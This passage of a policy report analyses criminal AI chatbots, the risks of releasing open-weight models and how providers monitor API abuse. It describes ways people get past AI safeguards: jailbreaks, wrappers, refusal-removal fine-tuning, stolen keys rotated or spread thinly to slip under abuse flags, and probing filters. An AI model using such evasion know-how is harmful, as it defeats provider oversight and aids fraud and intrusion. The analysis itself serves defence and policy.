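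Prices also suggest that attackers want mainstream models. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google found growing demand for stolen AI accounts and developer keys, and that marketplace prices more than doubled in 2026. Faster cancellation of stolen accounts could explain part of the price increase.

### What the incident reports leave out

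An AI provider sees only the misuse of its own models, so Anthropic's cases would involve Claude even if most criminals used something else. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it describes these as its most notable and novel rather than typical. It is more likely to write at length about a state-linked group that rebuilds its malware automatically than about a teenager who uses a Telegram bot to write one phishing email, even if there are thousands of such teenagers.

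Google's evidence is somewhat broader. Its September report drew on activity on Google's own services, tracking of known groups, and its subsidiary Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, according to CyberInsider. Mandiant can find traces of other companies' models on a victim's network. But organisations that hire specialist investigators tend to be large and have serious cases, so these investigations miss small frauds such as a fake invoice for $500. Nobody can tell from the invoice which model wrote it.

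Criminal chatbots would therefore barely appear in this evidence if their customers mostly commit small frauds. A hundred customers of a wrapper built on Claude might also look to Anthropic like one busy account. The reports are good evidence that some capable attackers use mainstream models directly, but they can't show what share of all criminals do.

Forum research partly fills this gap because it doesn't depend on a provider's records. In its 2026 study, Forescout found that advertisements for unrestricted underground models had nearly disappeared and that people who asked for WormGPT were often told to jailbreak a commercial model or run an open-weight one. Trellix found a busier market in the first half of the year, with price tiers, customer support, regular updates and some customer reviews. The two findings are partly compatible because Trellix counted AI products for every stage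 of an attack, not only chatbots. But Forescout seems to have overstated the decline, since sellers launched MessiahGPT and Luciferus that summer.

### Do novices need criminal chatbots?

One reading of this evidence is that AI-assisted crime relies mainly on mainstream models and much less on branded criminal chatbots. The case for this is strong for serious attacks. The wrappers' models are no better than the ones attackers can use directly, and their interfaces are often worse. The best-documented attacks of 2026 also used agents that could run commands, which a chat window on Telegram can't do.

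The other reading is that the chatbots matter because novices buy them. A novice may not know how to write a jailbreak, buy a stolen API key or install an open-weight model, and a service that answers at once for $8 or $50 a month saves the trouble of learning. The service also seems anonymous, because the buyer can often pay in cryptocurrency and needs no account with the company behind the model.

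This reading is most plausible for fraud, where a finished message may be most of what the criminal needs. Unlike malware, a phishing email doesn't have to run, and a novice can judge whether it sounds right. The reading is less plausible for hacking, where tests show that novices are likely to get stuck. But mainstream chatbots will also write many of the messages that fraudsters need, because a request for an invoice reminder or a friendly note to a colleague looks innocent. A criminal chatbot would then add only help with requests that a novice can't disguise, and any confidence that comes from not having to disguise them.

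Buyers are only partly anonymous. The seller may be able to see their internet addresses and messages, and customer databases can leak, as one WormGPT site's apparently did. Discount resellers can be riskier. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed customers' messages to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers.

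The known customer numbers are also small, at about 200 paying customers for each of two WormGPT services. So few customers could still do serious harm, but these two services are unlikely to have had much effect on total cybercrime.

Novices may get more help from products in which an expert has already done the difficult work, such as EvilTokens, which has a built-in jailbreak. Anthropic found several groups using free attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the structure for running AI agents. The playbooks in Google's September case could in principle be passed on the same way. Forescout also saw experienced criminals teach newcomers to use AI to build websites that spread password-stealing malware, then recruit those who did best. If expertise spreads mainly through such tools and training, novices could become more dangerous even while the market for criminal chatbots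 shrinks.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of criminal chatbots, so the claim that they give novices a special advantage remains plausible but untested. Researchers could run one by recruiting people without hacking experience and randomly assigning them to use a criminal chatbot, a mainstream chatbot, or web search and existing scripts. Each group would have the same amount of time to complete a simulated fraud and break into a practice network. The criminal chatbot's advantage would be the difference between its group's results and those of the better of the other two groups.

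## What do the findings imply for releasing open-weight models?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to assess marginal risk, which is the risk to society that the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Uplift is a similar comparison of tools for a single user. A model that writes phishing emails adds very little risk if many free models already write them equally well, but one that can break into company networks by itself might add a great deal.

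### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

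Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method doesn't always favour openness. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from faked sexual images of real people.

Criminal chatbots involve at least two threats, which give different answers:

| Step | Novice who wants phishing messages | Skilled attacker who wants working exploits |
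|---|---|---|
| Threat | Small frauds by people with little money or skill | Break-ins by people who can direct AI agents and pay for computing |
| Existing tools | Phishing kits, mainstream chatbots, wrappers, free uncensored models | Attack frameworks, stolen accounts with commercial models |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, warnings to the public, refusals by mainstream chatbots | Software updates, network monitoring, account bans by AI providers |
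| What a new release adds | Very little | Possibly a lot, if the model is much better than earlier open ones |
| How defenders can respond | The same filters work whoever wrote the message | They can use similar models to find and fix flaws first |
| Main uncertainty | How many novices would install a model themselves | Whether defenders act before attackers do |

There is fairly good evidence that open-weight models can help novice criminals. The original WormGPT wrote a persuasive email with a small model from 2021, and that model is still free.

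The evidence about skilled attackers has changed since 2024. At that time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models to find software flaws, and they couldn't tell whether tools advertised on the dark web relied on such models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, but the models of 2026 put both assumptions in doubt.

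The answer also depends on the alternative to releasing the weights. A developer could offer the model only through an API, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this is safe. Xanthorox ran on Gemini despite Google's safeguards. If criminals can already jailbreak a closed model or steal access to it, publishing its weights only replaces that unreliable access with permanent, private access.

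### Does the popularity of wrappers show that open weights add little?

Sellers of criminal chatbots can download good models for free, yet many rent or steal access to commercial ones. This suggests they consider open-weight models inferior, so another release would not help them much. Surveys disagree about which type these chatbots use more often, but the argument is reasonable for the branded services researchers have examined.

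It has three weaknesses. Some wrappers, such as KawaiiGPT, reportedly use open-weight models, so their popularity is partly evidence that renting is convenient.

The argument is also based on choices that sellers made when the best open models were much worse than the best closed ones. In 2023, for example, GPT-J was much less capable than ChatGPT. A seller who preferred Gemini to the open models of 2025 might choose an open model once one is good enough for customers' requests.

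If providers of closed models become stricter, some criminals may move to open ones. ReliaQuest quotes a Russian-language forum user who complained that GPT models had become more censored with every update and were now unusable. Other users were comparing models by how few restrictions they imposed. But Check Point Research found in early 2026 that forum users mostly responded to stricter rules by comparing commercial providers and sharing workarounds, not by running models on their own machines. A single developer used a commercial coding tool to create VoidLink, the most advanced malware in its report, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week.

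ReliaQuest argues that safeguards are useful even if they only push criminals onto weaker models, because the criminals then get worse results. That is true only while the alternatives are weaker. Stricter rules for closed models would do less good if an equally capable open model were available.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They find a closed model with the same score as an open model and count the months between the two releases.

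The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

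The longer test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had only a few such simulations. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

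Other measurements come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* lists its estimates since 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate. A separate analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 tests of various abilities.

| Measured by | Period or date | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
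| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |

AISI says the hacking gap has narrowed, but its 2026 figure is based on only two open models, and Epoch's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability grew slightly. So the evidence that the gap is less than a year is much stronger than the evidence that it is closing. The difference between public and private tests is another reason for caution, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make some models look better than they are.

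A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

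These results weaken the argument from wrappers but don't refute it. Sellers who want the best model still have to rent it. But GLM-5.2 is much better than the Gemini models available when Xanthorox launched, so a seller could now offer a service of that quality without depending on Google.

Closed models no longer have a price advantage either. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longest simulation runs cost about $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model performed worse.

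### Can malicious training make an open model dangerous?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible to estimate its worst-case risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with AI expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million. No known seller of criminal chatbots has shown such resources.

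The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, in which the player exploits a flaw to find hidden text. The model had a command line with security tools and could search the web, but the researchers blocked sites with the solutions.

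This training hardly improved its hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and remained below those of o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. In simulated networks, no version completed an attack without hints. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them.

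OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss to hack, partly because the model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and hacking exercises did little to correct these. If a company with OpenAI's resources gained so little, a seller who claims to have trained a far better hacking model needs strong evidence.

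OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't give rival open models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

They warn against judging releases only by marginal risk, because many small improvements can add up to a dangerous model. If each of ten releases were 5 percent more capable than the one before, the last would be 63 percent more capable than the original model. Developers should therefore also assess a model's absolute risk.

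### What could a new release add in 2026 and 2027?

A year later, an open-weight model was much better at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests, but failed against the protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have a reason to emphasise the contrast. But they also cite a CAISI assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

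Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code for security fixes before all users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 in computing. It did so for six Firefox releases. The attacker could steal saved passwords if a victim merely loaded a malicious page.

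This is stronger evidence of danger than a chatbot's willingness to write a keylogger, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because some attackers could do the same with stolen access to a closed model. An open model adds risk mainly because no provider can see an attacker preparing an attack or cancel their account.

The best closed models are further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

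No security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. But users can often turn off an open-weight model's safeguards themselves.

If open models remained four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would probably appear in the first half of 2027. This is a rough projection, and AISI cautions that earlier gaps don't predict whether open developers will repeat the largest recent jumps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

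### How much does irreversibility matter?

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Download sites can remove the files, but existing copies will keep working, and people can share them privately. By default, the developer can't see how people use these copies. Retiring the Davinci models stopped three criminal chatbots, but OpenAI could not have stopped a seller from running GPT-J on a private computer.

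This is a good reason for caution, but withholding the next model does not remove the models already public, so the argument depends on how much the new model adds. Waiting makes most sense when the addition could be large and is hard to estimate, because a developer can release the model later but can't take it back once it's out. If the model is no better than several free ones, waiting achieves little.

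The risk added by releasing a model can also fade, even though access to the model is permanent. GPT-J remains available, but it adds almost nothing to what criminals can do now because much better models have replaced it.

How much harm a developer prevents by withholding an open model depends on the available substitutes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the model, each causing $1,000 of damage. If the developer withholds it, 800 of them switch to an equally good substitute and 200 give up, which prevents $200,000 of the $1 million in damage.

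Now suppose that the new model is much stronger than the substitute, so a person who switches can cause only $200 of damage. The 800 people who switch then cause $160,000 of damage, and withholding the model prevents $840,000. Withholding it still stops only 200 people, but the other 800 do much less damage.

If *s* is the share of people who switch and *r* is the damage each can do with the substitute as a share of the damage possible with the new model, the share of damage prevented is:

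1 − *s* × *r*

| Damage per person with the substitute | Total damage if the developer withholds the model | Share of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $800,000 | 20% |
| $900 | $720,000 | 28% |
| $500 | $400,000 | 60% |
| $200 | $160,000 | 84% |

For phishing emails, the top row is probably closest to reality. The bottom row could apply to the first open model able to break into hardened networks. In practice *s* would probably fall as well, because fewer people would use a much worse substitute.

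Withholding a model's weights helps only until somebody else publishes an equally good model, which might happen within months. A delay that short would make little difference to phishing, but it can be enough time to find and repair many software flaws.

### Who benefits from open weights?

The example leaves out everyone who would use the model legally. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks. It also can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

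One benefit of open-weight models for security teams is privacy, since a hospital or bank can examine its own software and breach records without sending them to an AI company. Open models can also do work that closed ones sometimes refuse, such as writing exploits for a legitimate security test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. It also mentions Antares, a group of open-weight models from Cisco that look for flaws in code.

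Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points are plausible. A model that finds flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes the software and users install the update.

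Researchers also need weights to study how models work inside, and AISI uses them in some of its safety research. A fixed copy lets other scientists repeat an experiment after a company has retired the model. Open models also let businesses adapt them to their needs and depend less on a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone don't provide all of these benefits, since some research also requires the training data.

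### What are the alternatives to unrestricted release?

Developers and governments have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Publication of models above a set level of hacking ability | Tests may underestimate the model |
| Staged release | Attackers getting a new ability as soon as defenders do | Helps only if defenders use the time |
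| Filtering training data | The model learning specialist attack skills | General programming skill may be enough |
| Tamper resistance | Users removing safeguards through further training | No dependable method yet |
| Rules for hosting companies | Criminals renting large open models without checks | Doesn't reach private computers |

The marginal-risk argument most directly supports a capability threshold. The developer tests the model, including a version with its refusals removed, and keeps the weights private if the result is above a set limit. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). That limit would still allow the release of a model that matches the best closed model and so greatly exceeds every other open one. A stricter rule would compare the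 model with what people can already download.

In a staged release, a developer gives selected users access to a model before publishing its weights. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but developers of open-weight models could also give defenders early access. The delay before publishing the weights would have to be long enough for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities they find. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November, only 11 days later.

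Moonshot also tried to limit that model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related material from its training data and practice tasks while keeping its general coding skills. There is some reason to doubt that this worked, because OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model trained without that reduction. Removing all the relevant data might do more, but hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which a useful coding model has to learn. Only tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including tests after further training on hacking exercises, can show how well the filtering worked.

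Tamper-resistant models would keep their safeguards even if somebody trained them further. Wallace and colleagues list tamper resistance among the methods developers still need to create for future releases. Until then, a developer should assume that criminals can remove the refusals from any model it publishes.

Rules for hosting companies could affect people who rent open models. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals would therefore have to rent it or use stolen computers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated hosts know which models they are running and could work with developers to monitor use. Such rules might catch services like EvilTokens, which uses Llama at the hosting company Groq.

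As smaller models improve, this option will become less effective for any given level of ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best models within a year.

The evidence on criminal chatbots doesn't justify withholding ordinary open models, because criminals have too many other ways to produce phishing messages and simple malware. It gives more support to setting a threshold for hacking ability and delaying release when a model exceeds what is already public, so that defenders have time to prepare. Developers can combine these measures with data filtering, but should not rely on filtering or refusals alone.

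### Current policy in the United States, Europe and China

A voluntary White House framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet seem to include open-source models. The US government's CAISI has tested some open models and published assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. These assessments give defenders information but don't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights.

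The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. This threshold measures scale, so it would not by itself distinguish a model that is good at hacking from an equally large one that is bad at it.

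In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment later that month, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*.

China's rules matter most for the next release because Chinese companies developed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. American and European governments can regulate the companies that host these models in their own markets more easily than they can regulate the decision to publish them.

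## What do the findings imply for monitoring APIs?

A seller who uses a provider's model through an API sends every customer's request to that provider, which can usually read it. Monitoring can therefore expose wrappers, but not self-hosted models. How well it works depends mainly on how the seller got access and how many innocent customers the provider is willing to investigate.

### What the model's provider can see

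The system prompt is the most revealing thing a wrapper sends. ThreatDown found that Kriminal adds the same block of text, including the service's name, to every request. An xAI employee who read one such request would know what kind of customer had sent it. xAI could then search for the same text in other accounts, although a seller can reword a prompt in minutes.

The mix of requests under one key can also suggest that it belongs to a wrapper. Kriminal's most expensive tier offers four personas, which its code describes as specialists in tracing money, writing exploits, analysing documents and constructing identities. An accountant may trace payments and a security company may write exploits, but few businesses need all four. A wrapper's messages may also arrive in many languages and at all hours, because they come from unrelated people. Legal chatbot companies have similar traffic, so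 this sign is useful only alongside others.

Providers also hold information about each account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen AI access, describes what Microsoft collected through Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. Customers had to give their name, location and contact details. Microsoft kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and each request carried a label tying it to a customer's setup. A provider can also compare payment details and internet addresses across accounts. If five supposedly unrelated customers use the same card or server, one person may be running all five accounts.

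### Aggregators, stolen keys and zero retention

Some ways of getting access hide much of this information.

| How the seller gets access | Whose details the provider has | What is missing | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | The seller's, possibly false | Who the buyers are | The seller |
| Model aggregator | The aggregator's | Which customer sent the request | The aggregator |
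| Stolen key | The victim's | Who the thief is | The company hosting the thief's server |
| Account with zero retention | The account holder's | Past messages | The account holder, if it keeps its own records |

An aggregator's traffic mixes suspicious requests with those of thousands of honest customers. The provider can't ban the aggregator without cutting them all off, so it has to ask the aggregator to find the sender. The aggregator could make this easier by giving each customer a permanent random number and attaching it to their requests. The provider could then report the number of a customer who was sending jailbreaks without learning anybody's name.

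A stolen key causes a different problem because the account has a real owner and a history of the owner's use. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys had built a tool that switched between the keys so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with the owners' requests.

Stolen use is harder to notice when a thief spreads it over many companies' keys, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests a day, and an automatic filter wrongly flags 1,000 of them. A thief using the company's key adds 500 requests, of which the filter flags 150. The company's flags rise by 15 percent, which somebody might notice. If the thief instead spreads the 500 requests evenly over the keys of ten such companies, each company's flags rise by only 1.5 percent, which is less than the normal daily variation.

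Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's messages. Hospitals and law firms may need this to protect confidential records. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure stored nothing for customers who had permission to turn abuse monitoring off. To get permission, customers had to meet extra criteria and describe their intended use. Filters can still check each message as it passes, but investigators can't later read what an account sent, even if the messages came from a thief using a stolen key.

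Some customers also have permission to loosen the filters. Information Security Buzz reports that their API keys carry more prestige and that criminals would pay extra for them. Granting an exception to an honest customer therefore makes that customer's key a more attractive target for theft, so the accounts with the fewest restrictions need the most protection.

### Checks on customers and their keys

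The first control is an identity check at sign-up. Requiring a real name and payment card gives investigators a lead and discourages casual abuse, but determined criminals can get past the check. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over the verified sessions. The accounts were not with AI companies, but a chatbot seller could try the same methods against an AI company. Strict checks also make stolen accounts more valuable, because their owners have already passed the checks.

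The second control is finding leaked keys. An Azure key is 52 random characters, too long to guess, so thieves look for keys that developers have left in public code, apps and websites. A provider can search the same places and cancel the keys it finds, ideally before resellers get to them.

Cancelling a key does little good if the thief still controls the computer it came from. Anthropic found malware that kept sending new logins to the thief after the victim reset the old ones. Companies also store keys in gateways, programs that connect their software to several AI providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed LiteLLM gateways. The intruders stole credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

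Microsoft advises customers to use its identity system instead of keys for important work, or else to change their keys regularly. This probably does more than searching for leaks, because a login that expires after an hour is worth much less to a reseller than a key that works until somebody cancels it.

### Filters and false alarms

The third control is a set of classifiers, which are small models that sort messages into categories. Azure's classifiers checked both the prompt and the answer. According to the 2025 complaint, they covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four levels of severity, and customers could add a classifier for jailbreaks. None of the four categories covers fraud or malware, so a phishing email with no hateful, sexual or violent content could pass. A separate monitoring system checked for a wider range of banned content, including impersonation.

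Some requests look harmless to any classifier that reads them one at a time. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a fixed request for code and uses the reply to download and run more malware. Google's analysts judged that the request was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are abusive. A detector catches 95 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

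Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ 100,940 ≈ 0.9%

A flagged account is 94 times as likely to be abusive as one picked at random, but it is still almost certainly innocent. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 honest customers for each abusive one. If employees instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 16,800 hours.

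### Why it helps to look at the whole account

The detector in this example makes one judgement about each account. A provider can instead check every message and count each account's flags. Suppose its filter wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary messages and catches only 30 percent of messages from criminal services. Over 100 messages, an honest customer averages one flag and a criminal service averages 30. If employees review only accounts with at least ten flags, they will find practically all the criminal services. On average, fewer than one of the 9,999,000 honest accounts would reach ten flags by chance.

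In practice, though, the filter's mistakes are concentrated among certain users, such as companies that study malware and send suspicious messages all day. Suppose 20,000 of the honest accounts belong to security professionals and trigger the filter as often as criminals do. The reviewers then get 21,000 accounts, most of them innocent. If 19,000 of the professionals have already registered their work with the provider, the reviewers can set those accounts aside.

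| Method (all numbers invented) | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement per account | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Ten or more flags in 100 messages | About 1,000 | About 20,000 | 4.8% |
| The same, without registered professionals | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | 50% |

The example assumes that every abusive account sends at least 100 messages. A wrapper with a few dozen customers would do that quickly, but a fraudster who wants one letter a month would not. Counting flags therefore works better for finding people who resell access than for finding individual criminals.

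Signals outside the messages help separate the remaining cases. They include an API key that recently appeared in public code, a payment card used on a banned account, and a sudden change in where requests come from. Malware researchers have no particular reason to trigger these signals. A second classifier that reads the same messages would add much less, because it would tend to flag the same researchers as the first.

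Google has reported that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, at least some of which asked it to reason in the user's language. A single request like this looks innocent, but the range of questions led Google to conclude that the sender was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time. The case involved copying a model, not selling a criminal chatbot, but looking for patterns across many messages could also identify a wrapper's repeated system prompt.

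### Review, bans and shared intelligence

According to Microsoft's 2025 description of Azure, software checked how often a customer's messages triggered the classifiers and how serious the content was. Authorised employees could then read the flagged messages. If they confirmed the abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer and usually gave them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access. Microsoft could skip this step in severe or repeated cases.

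A warning email alerts the victim of a stolen key, who may not know about the theft, but it also alerts the operator of a wrapper, who can then open another account before losing the first. A provider that finds an obvious criminal system prompt has good reason to skip the warning.

A provider can close an account for breaking its terms, without proving a crime. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok's acceptable use policy, updated on 14 August 2026, bans jailbreaking and reselling the model's answers. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers from renting out its products. A wrapper like Kriminal breaks such rules regardless of what its buyers ask for.

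The companies' 2026 reports describe similar responses to abuse. Google disables the accounts and projects involved, then uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and train Gemini to refuse similar requests. Anthropic bans accounts, strengthens its safeguards, and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. In the ShinyHunters cases, it also contacted victims.

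Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards against hacking. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable went on general sale only in June 2026, the report covers activity up to August, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Stolen keys seem to delay detection, since both the hacktivist and a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used them for weeks. Providers could shorten such delays by sharing intelligence, because a thief who loses one provider's key often holds another's. They can exchange system prompts, server addresses and payment details without passing on customers' conversations. Outside researchers can also help, as Trend Micro did by sending Google its findings on Xanthorox.

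### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

Storm-2139, which Microsoft also calls FizzDogg, is the best-documented case of a provider taking AI resellers to court. The group sold access to image generators, not a criminal chatbot, but its service worked much like a wrapper built on stolen API keys.

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team learned that somebody was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft says the thieves collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites, but it said in its legal complaint that it did not know how they had obtained all of them.

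Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. According to the complaint, users typed a description into a simple form, and a relay server added a stolen key and sent the request to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, on Azure. The server then saved the image on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia.

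The form also told users when Azure had blocked a request, which helped them work out what the filters would accept. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. The software could remove the hidden label that identifies an image as AI-made, but many images still had the label, so investigators could trace them to Microsoft's service.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the abuse and revokes the first key |
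| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia |
| 10 January 2025 | The court makes the case public, including its order letting Microsoft seize a website |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam |
| 8 May 2025 | Microsoft says it is referring other people to law enforcement |

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* gives the filing date, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the date the filings became public. Microsoft sued under laws against computer intrusion, bypassing copyright protection, trademark infringement and organised crime, and made two claims under Virginia law. To show that a Virginia court could hear the case, it pointed to the Amazon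 computer and to web addresses managed by companies in the state.

Microsoft also identified two members in the United States, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, though it can bring them again. The amended complaint covers seven unnamed users. Three of them had apparently made no prohibited images, so the claims against them are based on the unauthorised access.

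The lawsuit produced information that monitoring alone could not have. After the court unsealed the files, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers, often to blame each other. One tip described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but the figure is doubtful because the sender may have been trying to shift blame. Members also published the lawyers' personal details and, in some cases, photographs.

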